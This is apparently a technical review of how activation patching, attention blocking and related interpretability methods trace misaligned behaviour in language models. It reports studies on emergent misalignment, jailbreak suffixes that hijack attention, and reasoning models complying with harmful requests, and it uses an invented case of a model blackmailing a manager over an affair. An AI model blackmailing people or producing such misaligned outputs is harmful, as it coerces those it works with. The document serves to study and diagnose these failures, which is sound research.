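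In this invented example, a model is about to write to a manager. An email in its prompt mentions either his affair or his holiday. We measure the logit of "expose", which would begin a threat, minus the logit of "thank".

1. Run the model on the "affair" prompt and store its activations. The logit difference is 3, so "expose" is about 20 times as likely as "thank".
2. Run it on the "holiday" prompt. The difference is −1, so "thank" is nearly three times as likely as "expose".
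3. Run the "holiday" prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one head, with the stored version. The network computes everything after that point as usual. The difference is now 2.

Researchers call the run that shows the behaviour "clean" and the other run "corrupted", even if the behaviour is harmful. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, turn the three measurements into a normalised score:

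$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 0.75$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can be negative or greater than 1. Two different patches can each score 0.75, so the scores aren't shares of a total. They become unreliable when the two prompts give similar results. If the clean and corrupted differences were only 0.1 apart, a trivial change of 0.05 would score 0.5.

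### Restoring an activation and corrupting it

The patch in the example copies a clean activation into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. It tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary. Both results hold only when the rest of the network is in the state that the receiving prompt produced.

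Patching in the two directions can give different results. Suppose that heads A and B both carry information about the affair. The table shows the logit difference after we patch only head A, when either head is enough to produce the threat and when both are needed.

| How the heads combine | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 3 | 3 |
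| Both heads are needed | −1 | −1 |

If either head alone can produce the threat, restoring A brings the threat back completely, but corrupting A has no effect because B still produces it. If both heads are needed, restoring A alone has no effect, but corrupting it removes the threat. An experimenter who patches one head at a time in only one direction could therefore miss both heads. Patching in both directions, and then patching the heads together, distinguishes the two cases.

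Restoring a late activation also restores the effects of the earlier computation it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a unit in a later feed-forward block responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the unit's output is enough to produce "Prize", but restoring the head's output is not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting either one breaks the completion. The head still matters when restoring the unit is enough, because the unit's stored output already depended on the head.

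### Blocking attention between positions

To block attention, an experimenter chooses the positions that may not read, the positions they may not read from, and the heads and layers where this applies. The corresponding attention weights then become zero. Different choices of blocked links test different things, as in this continuation of the invented example:

| Links blocked in every layer | Logit difference |
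|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| From the last position to "affair" | 2.6 |
| From every later position to "affair" | −0.8 |

Blocking only the last position from attending to "affair" has little effect, because other positions can still read the word and pass the information on. Blocking every later position prevents this and has a much larger effect. The difference suggests that most of the influence reached the last position through intermediate positions, so a heatmap for the last position would be a poor guide to how much "affair" mattered. Repeating the test a few layers at a time can show where in the network the information moves from "affair" to later positions.

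Blocking even an uninformative token can change the output, as in the earlier three-token example, so it helps to block an irrelevant token with a similar attention weight as a control. Blocking also doesn't remove copies of the information elsewhere in the text. If the chain of thought has already mentioned the affair, the model can still attend to that mention when attention to the email is blocked.

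### Following one path

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the changed activation. Path patching restricts it to one chosen receiver. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum. If head A writes directly into the input of a later head B, we can subtract A's current output from B's input and add the stored one:

$$x_B' = x_B - o_A + o_A^{\text{stored}}$$

Here $x_B$ is B's original input, $o_A$ is A's output in this run, and $o_A^{\text{stored}}$ is its output in the other run. All other components receive their original inputs.

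Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Patching the direct path from A to the output changes the output only in the second arrangement.

An experimenter can also patch only B's query, key or value. This helps when one sentence redirects attention to another, for example when a sentence about the model's replacement makes a later head attend to "affair". The sentence influenced where B attended if patching the path into B's query removes the effect, and what B copied if patching the path into B's value removes it.

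### Estimating many patches at once

Each patch normally needs its own run, which becomes expensive for small components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion separate neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient instead:

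$$\text{estimated change} = \left(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}\right)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the activation and $m$ is the measured output, such as the logit difference. The formula uses the gradient from the corrupted run and assumes that $m$ changes in proportion to $a$, even when the change in $a$ is large. Computing the estimates for all the activations takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

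The estimate can also miss important components. Kramár and colleagues identify two causes, one of which comes from the attention weights. Suppose a head chooses between two positions whose scores differ by 8. The higher-scoring position gets a weight of 0.9997, where the softmax is nearly flat. If a patch lowers that position's score by 10, its weight drops by 0.88 to 0.12, but the gradient-based estimate is a drop of only 0.003. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the steps that follow.

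The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. If the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.5, the total is 0.5, but a gradient that overestimates the indirect effect by a third gives a total of zero. To avoid missing such components, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate while removing the gradient through one layer at a time. Even with these corrections, they use the estimates only to decide which components to patch first, then confirm the leading candidates with real patches.

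### Replacing weights and values separately

An attention head's output depends on its attention weights and on the value vectors they multiply. An experimenter can combine the weights from one run with the values from another to test whether a difference in behaviour comes from which tokens the model attends to or from the information it takes from them. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* for a failure in which models break a rule because a retrieved document suggests something else.

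Each of the 1,271 test cases combines a task, a rule and a retrieved text. In one case, the rule requires strictly vegan pastry and the user asks for an authentic tiramisu. The conflicting text calls for eggs and mascarpone, while a supportive text agrees with the rule. Across nine models, an average of 78 percent of answers were valid when the text repeated the rule and 26 percent when it conflicted with the rule.

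In four open models, Jiang and colleagues then measured the log-probability of the allowed answers minus that of the answers suggested by the conflicting text. The gap in this measure between the supportive and conflicting runs usually peaked within the first few tokens of the answer. At an early step where the gap was large, they replaced parts of the attention output in the conflicting run with parts from the supportive run. The table shows how far this moved the model towards the allowed answers.

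| Model | Change from replacing both | Share from values alone | Share from weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.37 | 68.3% | 15.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.18 | 67.7% | 12.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.32 | 64.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.69 | 82.6% | 8.5% |

In all four models, the values mattered far more than the weights, so comparing heatmaps of the two runs would have shown only the smaller part of the difference. When the replacement covered only the retrieved text, the values accounted for 52 to 85 percent of the effect and the weights for 18 to 26 percent. The shares don't add up to 100 percent because weights and values also interact.

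These results depend on how the prompts differed. The retrieved text said different things in each prompt, so we would expect the values to differ. If both prompts had contained the same two documents and differed only in which one the user asked about, the weights might have mattered more. The supportive and conflicting texts were also written separately, so their words didn't line up. A weight patched from one run into the other may have fallen on an unrelated word, which could make the weights look less important than they are.

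Jiang and colleagues also found evidence that information about the conflict had spread beyond the retrieved text to other prompt positions before the model answered. They identified directions in the value contributions that separated conflicting from supportive runs, then removed those directions in new conflicting cases. In Llama-3-8B, removing directions found at the positions of the retrieved text moved the model towards allowed answers by 0.11, while removing those found at all the other prompt positions moved it by 0.63.

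### From a component to a token

Finding a head that matters doesn't identify a responsible token. To connect the two, an experimenter can patch the residual stream at each position and layer in turn. Nanda did this in GPT-2 Small with the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model completes with "Mary". In the corrupted version, Mary gives the bag. In the early layers, only patches at the position of the giver's name restored the clean answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last position without appearing at any other word in between. Patching the name's position before the first layer is the same as changing the word itself, so the results trace the effect from a word in the prompt to the output.

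A patch at the right position can still fail if it is applied at too late a layer. In Gemma-3-12B, Jiang and colleagues' patch at the answer position moved the model by 4.96 towards allowed answers, but patching every retrieved-text position at the chosen layer moved it by only 0.47. The retrieved text must still have caused the difference in the model's output, because the researchers changed nothing else in the prompt. By that layer, most of its influence had already reached other positions. An experimenter who wants to rule out a token should therefore patch its position from the earliest layers onwards.

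For a suspicious word such as "affair", the procedure has three steps:

1. Patch the residual stream at the word's position with activations from a prompt that has a neutral word there. Repeat this at successive layers to see when the information leaves.
2. Block or patch the path from that position to the position where the model starts the threat. If this removes only part of the effect, test paths through intermediate positions.
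3. Move the word and repeat the test, to check whether the effect follows its content or stays at its place.

The third step is necessary because a position can matter regardless of which word is there, as with the first position in GPT-2. For the sentence about John and Mary, Heimersheim and Nanda describe replacing the names to change the content, and swapping the names' places without changing who receives the object to change only the order. In the blackmail example, we could put the affair in the second email and the holiday in the fifth, then exchange them. If the effect moves to the fifth email, it follows the content. If it stays with the second email, the position or the surrounding text is responsible.

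### When the output is long

The logit difference between "expose" and "thank" covers only one word choice, but a threat can take many forms. To measure the effect on blackmail, the experimenter has to sample many full replies from the patched model and count those that contain blackmail. If the patch is at a position in the prompt, it must stay in place while the model generates each new token, because later positions continue to attend to that position.

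With 200 replies for each version, a drop from 60 to 45 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25 points. The experimenter also needs replies generated with an irrelevant patch, since any disturbance might make a model less likely to carry out a complicated plan.

Jiang and colleagues also tested their intervention on complete answers, generating one per prompt by always taking the most likely token. On 219 conflicting cases, valid answers rose from 38 to 51 with Llama-3-8B and from 56 to 68 with Qwen3-14B. Patches of the same size from random sources had almost no effect. These gains of about 6 percentage points are real but small, given that about 72 percent of Llama-3-8B's answers were valid with supportive text. Later steps could probably still use the conflicting text and undo the correction. A large change in the preference for the next word may therefore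 have only a small effect on the finished reply.

### How far the result depends on the set-up

Critics of patching point out that the components it identifies depend on experimental choices. Zhang and Nanda tested how much this matters by repeating earlier experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters. An earlier method for studying how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city a landmark is in, corrupted the landmark's name by adding random noise to its vectors. This produced a clear peak in the middle feed-forward blocks. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, and almost vanished when Zhang and Nanda replaced the name with another landmark's instead.

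The results also depended on which words were corrupted. In the task about John and Mary, three heads copy the right name to the output. Corrupting the second mention of the giver missed most of these heads, while corrupting the two names in the first clause revealed all three with almost every technique.

Results also vary with the measure. In the facts experiment with swapped names, Zhang and Nanda found that the effects at the last token of the landmark's name were 4.3 times as large as those at its middle tokens when measured in probabilities, but 1.2 times as large when measured in logit differences. Probabilities exaggerate some effects because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. They can also hide components that work against the answer. If corruption has already reduced the answer's probability to 3 percent,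 no patch can lower it by more than 3 percentage points.

Both pairs of researchers generally prefer the logit difference, but it has a weakness. A patch that only damages the model can lower the logit of the wrong answer, which raises the logit difference as if the patch had restored the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately and using several measures.

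Their reply to the broader criticism is that different corrupted prompts trace different information, so we should expect different results. This is convincing when the prompts change different facts, but it doesn't explain why adding noise and swapping a name give such different results for the same fact. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise itself is the problem in that case.

### Activations that no text produces

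Noise and zeros can put a network into states that never occur in normal use. In the task about John and Mary, the three name-copying heads gave the right name an average weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second mention of the giver, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Swapping the name instead preserved the heads' normal pattern, with the roles reversed. The noise had therefore disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information.

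This also affected how much patches could restore. After a name swap, Zhang and Nanda recovered the whole logit difference (a score of 1.04) by restoring the values of the heads that guide the name-copying heads. After noise, the same patch scored only 0.49. An experimenter who used noise could easily underestimate how much those heads matter.

Replacing an activation with its average over many texts is somewhat better than setting it to zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for patching models that score other models' replies, offers zeroing when no matched pair is available, though according to its documentation this produces unnatural states. Matched prompts reduce this problem but don't remove it. Every activation in the patched run comes from a real text or follows from the patch, but there may be no single text that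 would produce them all together.

### When other components make up for the loss

The network can partly compensate for a patch. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but replacing its output with one from an unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the missing 0.3 self-repair. They measured it for individual heads in models from several families, using a million tokens of ordinary text for Pythia-1B, and found it in many later layers. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after they removed a helpful head.

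Some of this compensation comes from normalisation, the rescaling of the final vector before the model computes the logits. Removing a head's output usually makes that vector shorter. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which makes everything that remains larger:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the removal, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. With an original logit of 15, a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. Shrinking the vector by 2 percent therefore offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda suggest that normalisation may account for 30 percent of self-repair, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

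Other compensation comes from components that were counteracting the removed one. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The backup heads mentioned earlier also compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier study in which compensation made up for about 70% of the original effect.

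Self-repair is a serious problem when measuring what a head normally contributes. It matters less when measuring what would happen without the head, because the fall of 0.3 is exactly the total effect of removing it. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stand out even after partial compensation. Borderline components are easier to miss. Restoring activations in a corrupted run can help find components with backups, because restoring any one of them is enough to bring the behaviour back.

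### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction within an activation, hoping to isolate a concept such as "secret". In 2023, Makelov and others warned that this can mislead them, because the patched direction may change the output by activating a route through the model that neither original prompt used.

A vector with two entries can show how this works. The first entry is 1 in the "affair" prompt and 0 in the "holiday" prompt, but later layers don't use it. The second entry is 0 in both prompts, and later layers multiply it by 4 and add the result to the logit of "expose". Suppose a search algorithm picks the diagonal direction, which combines the two entries equally. Patching along it changes the "holiday" vector from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the logit rises by 2. Patching the whole vector instead gives (1, 0) and leaves the logit unchanged,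 because the first entry has no effect and the second is the same in both prompts. From the diagonal patch alone, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that they had found where the model stores the affair.

Wu and others replied that this definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations that most researchers would accept, and that the reported examples resulted from how Makelov and others had trained and tested their directions. The dispute is about how often the problem arises and which cases count as illusions, not about the arithmetic. Patching the whole activation as well is a useful check. If patching a single direction has a large effect and patching the full activation has none, the direction doesn't explain the difference between the two prompts.

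### Where a patch works and what it depends on

Even patching in a whole clean activation may restore an answer without supplying the missing information. In *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, Tai (2026) studied arithmetic problems wrapped in extra text, such as a puzzle, that made a model answer incorrectly. At one layer, Tai replaced the activation for the first generated token with the one from a run without the wrapper. On 100 problems with the puzzle wrapper, this recovered the right answer 47 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 39 percent for Llama 3 8B.

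Tai tested whether the patch worked because the clean activation carried the right answer or the plan for reaching it. He kept the layer fixed and instead patched in a random vector, a vector of zeros, or an activation from a different layer. In both models, the clean activation's advantage over the random vector was within a margin he treated as too small to matter, though its advantage over zeros was clearer. The patch may therefore have worked mainly by interrupting the wrong course of reasoning, since a random vector of suitable size did nearly as well. With a different wrapper, made of misleading worked examples, the clean activation did have an advantage in Llama 3, but Tai tested this with only one random seed.

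Tai also proves that no analysis of clean patches alone can determine whether random vectors would have worked equally well or failed, because any set of recovery rates from clean patches is possible in either case. The same concern applies to Merrill and Srivastava's result for GPT-OSS-20B, where activations from unrelated deceptive sentences worked nearly as well as those from honest sentences.

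A component that passes this test may not be where the behaviour originates. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, point out that a component can look decisive because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier ones. They therefore kept the prompt the same and copied learned parameters, rather than activations, from a model trained to follow instructions into a counterpart without that training. Parameters in early layers were the likely source of the ability, while heads in the middle layers mostly gathered and routed the signal.

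The most useful control for a claim about a token changes the token's content and keeps everything else the same. If pasting in activations from the word "affair" raises the rate of blackmail, the experimenter should also try activations from "holiday", activations from an unrelated word, and a random vector of the same magnitude. The experimenter can conclude that the affair was responsible only if the "affair" patch raises the rate clearly more than all the others.

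## What internal interventions have shown about misaligned outputs

Most researchers who patch or steer a misbehaving model want to know which layers, attention heads or features produce the behaviour, and they rarely look for the token that caused it. Their experiments are still relevant to attention weights, because several compare something easily read from a model with the effect of an intervention.

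### Emergent misalignment

Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, the spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow training set to unrelated subjects. Betley and others demonstrated it in 2025 with insecure code, and Turner and others with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, each on one of these three kinds of advice. They gave each copy 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times each. A judge model rated between 27 and 35 percent of the answers as coherent but misaligned.

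An attention heatmap helps little here because the question may be ordinary and the decisive difference is in the training text. Masud and Parvez looked there for the tokens responsible. Other researchers study the trained model by comparing its activations with the original model's, or its bad answers with its good ones.

### Ranking features by their estimated effect

An earlier OpenAI study by Wang and others examined emergent misalignment with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a latent or a feature, and many features correspond to a recognisable theme. The dictionary typically holds two million features, far too many to test one at a time, so Wang and colleagues tested only those whose activation changed most over the bad training. They tested each one by steering,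 which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model writes.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features that differ most need not cause the behaviour, so the important ones may never reach the steering test. Their alternative makes the selection with a single model:

1. Find prompts that sometimes lead to a misaligned completion and sometimes to an aligned one, and sample one of each.
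2. At each token of the prompt, estimate how much less likely the misaligned completion would become if a feature had its average strength there instead of its actual strength.
3. Make the same estimate for the aligned completion and subtract it.
4. Average the differences over the prompt's tokens and over all the pairs, and keep the 100 features with the highest averages.

The estimate for feature $i$ at token $t$ is

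$$\delta_{i,t} = -\left(g_t\cdot d_i\right)\left((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_t$ is the activation at a middle layer, and $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient $g_t$ measures how the loss on the completion responds to small changes in the activation. It is negative along $d_i$ when strengthening the feature would make the completion more likely. As with attribution patching, the estimate is poor when the gradient varies a lot.

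In this invented example, feature A is 10 units above its average at some token, and its gradient is −0.05 for both completions. It scores 0.5 for each, so the difference is zero. Feature B is 2 units above its average, and its gradient is −0.5 for the misaligned completion and +0.1 for the aligned one. It scores 1.0 and −0.2, a difference of 1.2. Feature A is five times as far above its average as feature B, but it does not favour the misaligned completion over the aligned one.

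Both completions in a pair follow the same prompt, and later tokens can't affect earlier positions, so the activations at the prompt's tokens are identical. The difference in score therefore comes entirely from the gradients. A ranking based only on how active the features were in the prompt would be the same for both completions.

In their first case study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a model trained to give inaccurate health information and 35 pairs of completions. They compared a list of features chosen by attribution with a list of the 100 features whose activation differed most between this model and a separate aligned one. They steered with each feature from the two lists, suppressing it in the misaligned model or strengthening it in the aligned one, and GPT-5 graded the new completions. The attribution list contained more features that could steer the behaviour, both towards misalignment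 and away from it, and its features had a larger average effect. Both results held in a second case study, which used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't find this surprising, because only the attribution score estimates an effect on the misaligned completions. Training on health advice may strengthen many features unrelated to whether the model misbehaves. They expect activation differences to do even worse after broader training, which teaches a model more varied behaviour.

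However, the activation list comes from comparing two models, while the attribution list comes from comparing good and bad completions from one model. Some of the attribution list's advantage may therefore come from the paired completions and not from the estimate of effect. Ranking features by how much their activation differed between one model's misaligned and aligned completions would help separate the two explanations.

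In the OpenAI study, ranking features by change in activation found the influential ones less well than ranking them by estimated effect. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed tokens, ranking by raw attention weight likewise worked less well than ranking by contribution. A weight or an activation can be large for reasons unrelated to the output. The comparison is limited, because an activation difference is not an attention weight and the OpenAI study didn't measure attention.

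### The "provocative" feature

The same feature had the highest attribution score in both case studies. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent, the largest increases for any feature on either list. The words it promotes most directly include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil". GPT-5 described the texts that activate it most as long political arguments and emotionally charged commentary, and the steered completions as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature.

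A grader would probably mark incendiary text as misaligned whatever had produced it, so the 53 percent doesn't establish that this feature caused the original bad health model's answers. The attribution score is better evidence because it was computed on the model's own completions. Dupre la Tour and Mossing draw the same distinction between gradients, which find features that could cause a completion, and attribution, which also requires the feature to have been active. The most direct check is to suppress the feature in the misaligned model and measure how far misalignment falls.

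The study identifies features rather than tokens. Its formula scores each prompt token separately, but the last step averages these scores to reduce noise. Even without the averaging, a high score would apply to a position at a middle layer rather than to the word at that position.

### Copying heads and layers between models

Haseeb and Tahir looked for attention heads behind emergent misalignment. For each of their three models, they computed a direction as the difference between the average activations over 50 misaligned answers and over 50 aligned ones. They then copied one head's output at a time from the trained model into the original, and measured how far each copy moved the vector at the last prompt token along that direction. Three of the 368 heads tested ranked in the top five for all three models.

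Next, as each trained model wrote answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those the original model computed on the same text. As a control, they did the same for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
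| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is good evidence that the heads contribute to the misaligned behaviour, because the test measured that behaviour directly and the answers stayed coherent. But the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, and for the medical model the 95 percent interval for the advantage over random heads is about 2 to 20 points. Because Haseeb and Tahir replaced whole head outputs, the result also doesn't show which tokens the heads took information from, or whether attention weights or values mattered more. They ranked the heads by the effect of patching, not by the size of any attention weight.

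Part of the misalignment seems to arise while the model processes the prompt. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tested this in a model trained on financial data with a penalty at layer 20 meant to prevent emergent misalignment. After two rounds of training, about 32 percent of the model's answers were misaligned despite the penalty. Making the activations at the prompt's tokens more like the original model's reduced that rate, most of all when done at layers before layer 20. The intervention changed the activations at all the prompt's tokens together, so the result doesn't show which tokens contributed to the misalignment.

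In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) studied where in a model ordinary preference training takes effect. This training teaches a model to give the answers people prefer. The experiment used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and 80 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, in which people had preferred one answer to the other. Chaudhury copied the tuned model's activations into the base model one layer at a time and measured the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Copying activations into the middle layers raised this difference most, and Chaudhury concludes that alignment is concentrated there.

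That conclusion is doubtful. If a patch replaces the residual stream at every position, everything the later layers compute follows from the tuned model's activations. A patch at the last layer should then nearly reproduce the tuned model. A larger effect from a patch at a middle layer would mean that the mixture of the two networks favours the preferred answers more than the tuned model does, which may be an artefact of mixing them.

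Chaudhury also used a regression to predict the gain from how far each layer's activations had moved. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient (−0.18), so pairs in which that layer had changed more tended to show smaller gains. Here too, larger changes did not predict larger benefits. The study tested one small model and generated no answers, so at most it shows that a particular layer matters for scoring existing text.

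### A word the model was told not to use

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) compared attention weights when a model failed and succeeded at the same task. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 short prompts to complete with one word, such as one about the capital of France, and told it not to use the obvious answer. Breaking this rule is only mildly misaligned, but it is unambiguous because a program can check whether the word appears. The model used the forbidden word in 5 percent of samples when that word would have been unlikely without the instruction, and in 44 percent when its probability would have been at least 80 percent.

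Rana averaged the attention weights over all heads and layers at the position where the answer begins. The forbidden word got more attention than the words "Do not" in 89.6 percent of the failures and 92.6 percent of the successes. Somebody who looked only at the failures could easily conclude that attending to the word had led the model to say it. An earlier version of the paper classified the failures without checking how common their signatures were among successes.

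Attention to the forbidden word therefore doesn't distinguish failures from successes. It could still contribute to some failures, since a cause can be present in successes too. Testing this would require blocking attention to the word, which Rana leaves to later work. Comparing probabilities was more informative. Adding the prohibition raised the forbidden word's probability in 27 percent of failures and 13 percent of successes. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a failure requires the word to be likely.

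Rana then took 125 failures and 125 successes and replaced the residual stream at the answer position with the one from a run without the prohibition. The table shows the change in the forbidden word's probability, in percentage points.

| Layer patched | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 1 | less than 1 |
| 18–19 | +1 to +3 | −1 to 0 |
| 20–23 | +1 to +6 | −5 to −14 |
| 24–25 | +2 to +7 | −14 to −15 |
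| 26–27 | +24 to +38 | −11 to −14 |

Layer 27 is the last, so patching it reproduces the run without the prohibition. The 38-point rise is therefore just the amount by which the prohibition had lowered the forbidden word's probability in the successes. Patching layer 25 raises the probability by at most 7 points, because the last two layers can still read the prohibition from earlier positions and suppress the word. Most of the suppression therefore happens very late. In the failures, removing the prohibition's effect made the forbidden word less likely on average, so naming the word had made the model more likely to use it in at least some of these cases.

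Replacing only one layer's attention output changed the probability by 10 points at most. Attention must still have brought the prohibition to the answer position, but no single layer's heads accounted for most of the effect. For the words with the highest initial probability, the last feed-forward block added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while the attention heads in that layer subtracted 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. The larger difference was therefore in the feed-forward block, which has no attention weights, although it works on what the heads have delivered. Rana thus locates the difference in a range of layers at one position, not in a token of the prompt.

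### The first token of the reasoning

Models that write a chain of thought sometimes comply with harmful requests that closely related models refuse. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) traced this to the start of the reasoning. They extracted directions associated with refusal from ordinary chat models and measured them in reasoning models from the same families. While the reasoning models processed a harmful prompt, their refusal signal remained partly similar to that of the chat models, but it dropped sharply at the first generated token.

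To test whether that moment matters, they forced the reasoning to begin with words about safety, or added the refusal directions to the activations only at the first token. The table shows how often two models then gave unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests.

| Change at the start of the reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
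| "Let's think about safety first." | 24.6% | 10.5% |
| Refusal directions added | 15.0% | 7.4% |

A single word had a large effect on behaviour, and longer phrases were not consistently better. Yang and colleagues also trained an artificial token for each model to make it safer. Placing the token right before the reasoning reduced unsafe answers to 4.8 percent in the Qwen model and 2.2 percent in the Llama model. Tokens trained for the start of the prompt instead gave rates of 64.9 and 41.9 percent, higher than with no token.

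These experiments show that intervening at the start of the reasoning works, but not that the original first token caused the unsafe answers. That token was nearly always "Okay" or "Alright", even in runs that ended in a refusal. The researchers tried only replacements about safety, such as "Safety" for "Okay". In Tai's arithmetic problems, a random vector did almost as well as the clean activation, so any departure from the usual start might be enough here too. Testing a neutral opening such as "Today" would show whether it is. Some of the improvement also reflects a general tendency to refuse. With the longest phrase, the over-refusal rate on a separate test rose from 13 to 38 percent in the Qwen model and from 5 to 22 percent in the Llama model.

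Yang and colleagues also scored the prompt's tokens, using gradients to explain why the models began with "Okay" and not "Sorry". When the reasoning models' final answer was harmful, the top score among instruction words and formatting, such as "Write", was 3.5 times the top score among harmful words. The ratio was 3.3 when the models eventually refused, so this pattern also barely separates harmful answers from refusals. The researchers didn't remove the high-scoring words to check their effect.

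### What a direct test would need

Blocking attention can link an unsafe answer to a specific part of the prompt. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found that stopping the last prompt tokens from attending to adversarial text usually turned compliance into refusal.

A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that ranks tokens by attention weight on a misaligned output and then checks the ranking by patching or resuming. *AttnTrace* (2025) is the closest. It uses attention to trace an output back to texts in the context when an attacker has planted misleading material. Bogdan and colleagues compared attention with resampling, but on mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues' toxicity experiment used learned or optimised scores and had no random control.

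Much of the necessary procedure already exists. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) trained a classifier to find the user's words that lead to unsafe replies over a long conversation. They deleted the top-scoring 15 percent of the user's words, had the model write its replies again, and compared the result with deleting the same number of random words or words from a list of risky terms. When the final reply was still unsafe without any deletion, deleting the top-scoring words made it safe 84 percent of the time, more often than either control did.

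Deleting that many words may remove the harmful request itself, which could partly explain a safer reply. A related test measured only whether the classifier's verdict changed. The top-scoring words changed it in 48 percent of conversations, while random words from the messages the classifier selected changed it in 44 percent. Finding the right message therefore mattered much more than finding the right words in it. A ranking of words by attention would need the same comparison with random words from the selected messages.

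A direct test could start with 60 scenarios in which a model misbehaves in 20 to 80 percent of runs, so that the rate can rise or fall. For every sentence in each prompt, the experimenters would write a neutral replacement of the same length, so that each altered prompt differs from the original in only one sentence.

Researchers would also have to fix the ranking of sentences by attention weight before generating any altered version. That means choosing the heads, layers and output position, whether to exclude the first token, and how to combine the weights of a sentence's tokens. In a model with over a thousand heads, someone who chooses afterwards can probably find a head that gave the most attention to a sentence that turned out to matter.

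For each scenario, the experimenters would compare five versions of the prompt:

- the original
- one with the most attended sentence replaced
- one with a random sentence replaced
- one with a sentence of similar length and position replaced
- one with the sentence replaced that a reader, who hasn't seen the weights, thinks responsible

The position-matched control is needed because the first token and recent text receive higher attention weights whatever they contain. Comparing the weights with the reader's choice tests whether they add anything to common sense.

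The outcome should be the rate of misbehaviour in newly generated replies. The judge should apply a fixed rule without knowing which version each reply came from. A second judge is worthwhile because judges can disagree. When Subramanian and colleagues regenerated 182 unsafe conversations without deleting anything, one judge rated 99 of the final replies unsafe and another rated only 51 unsafe.

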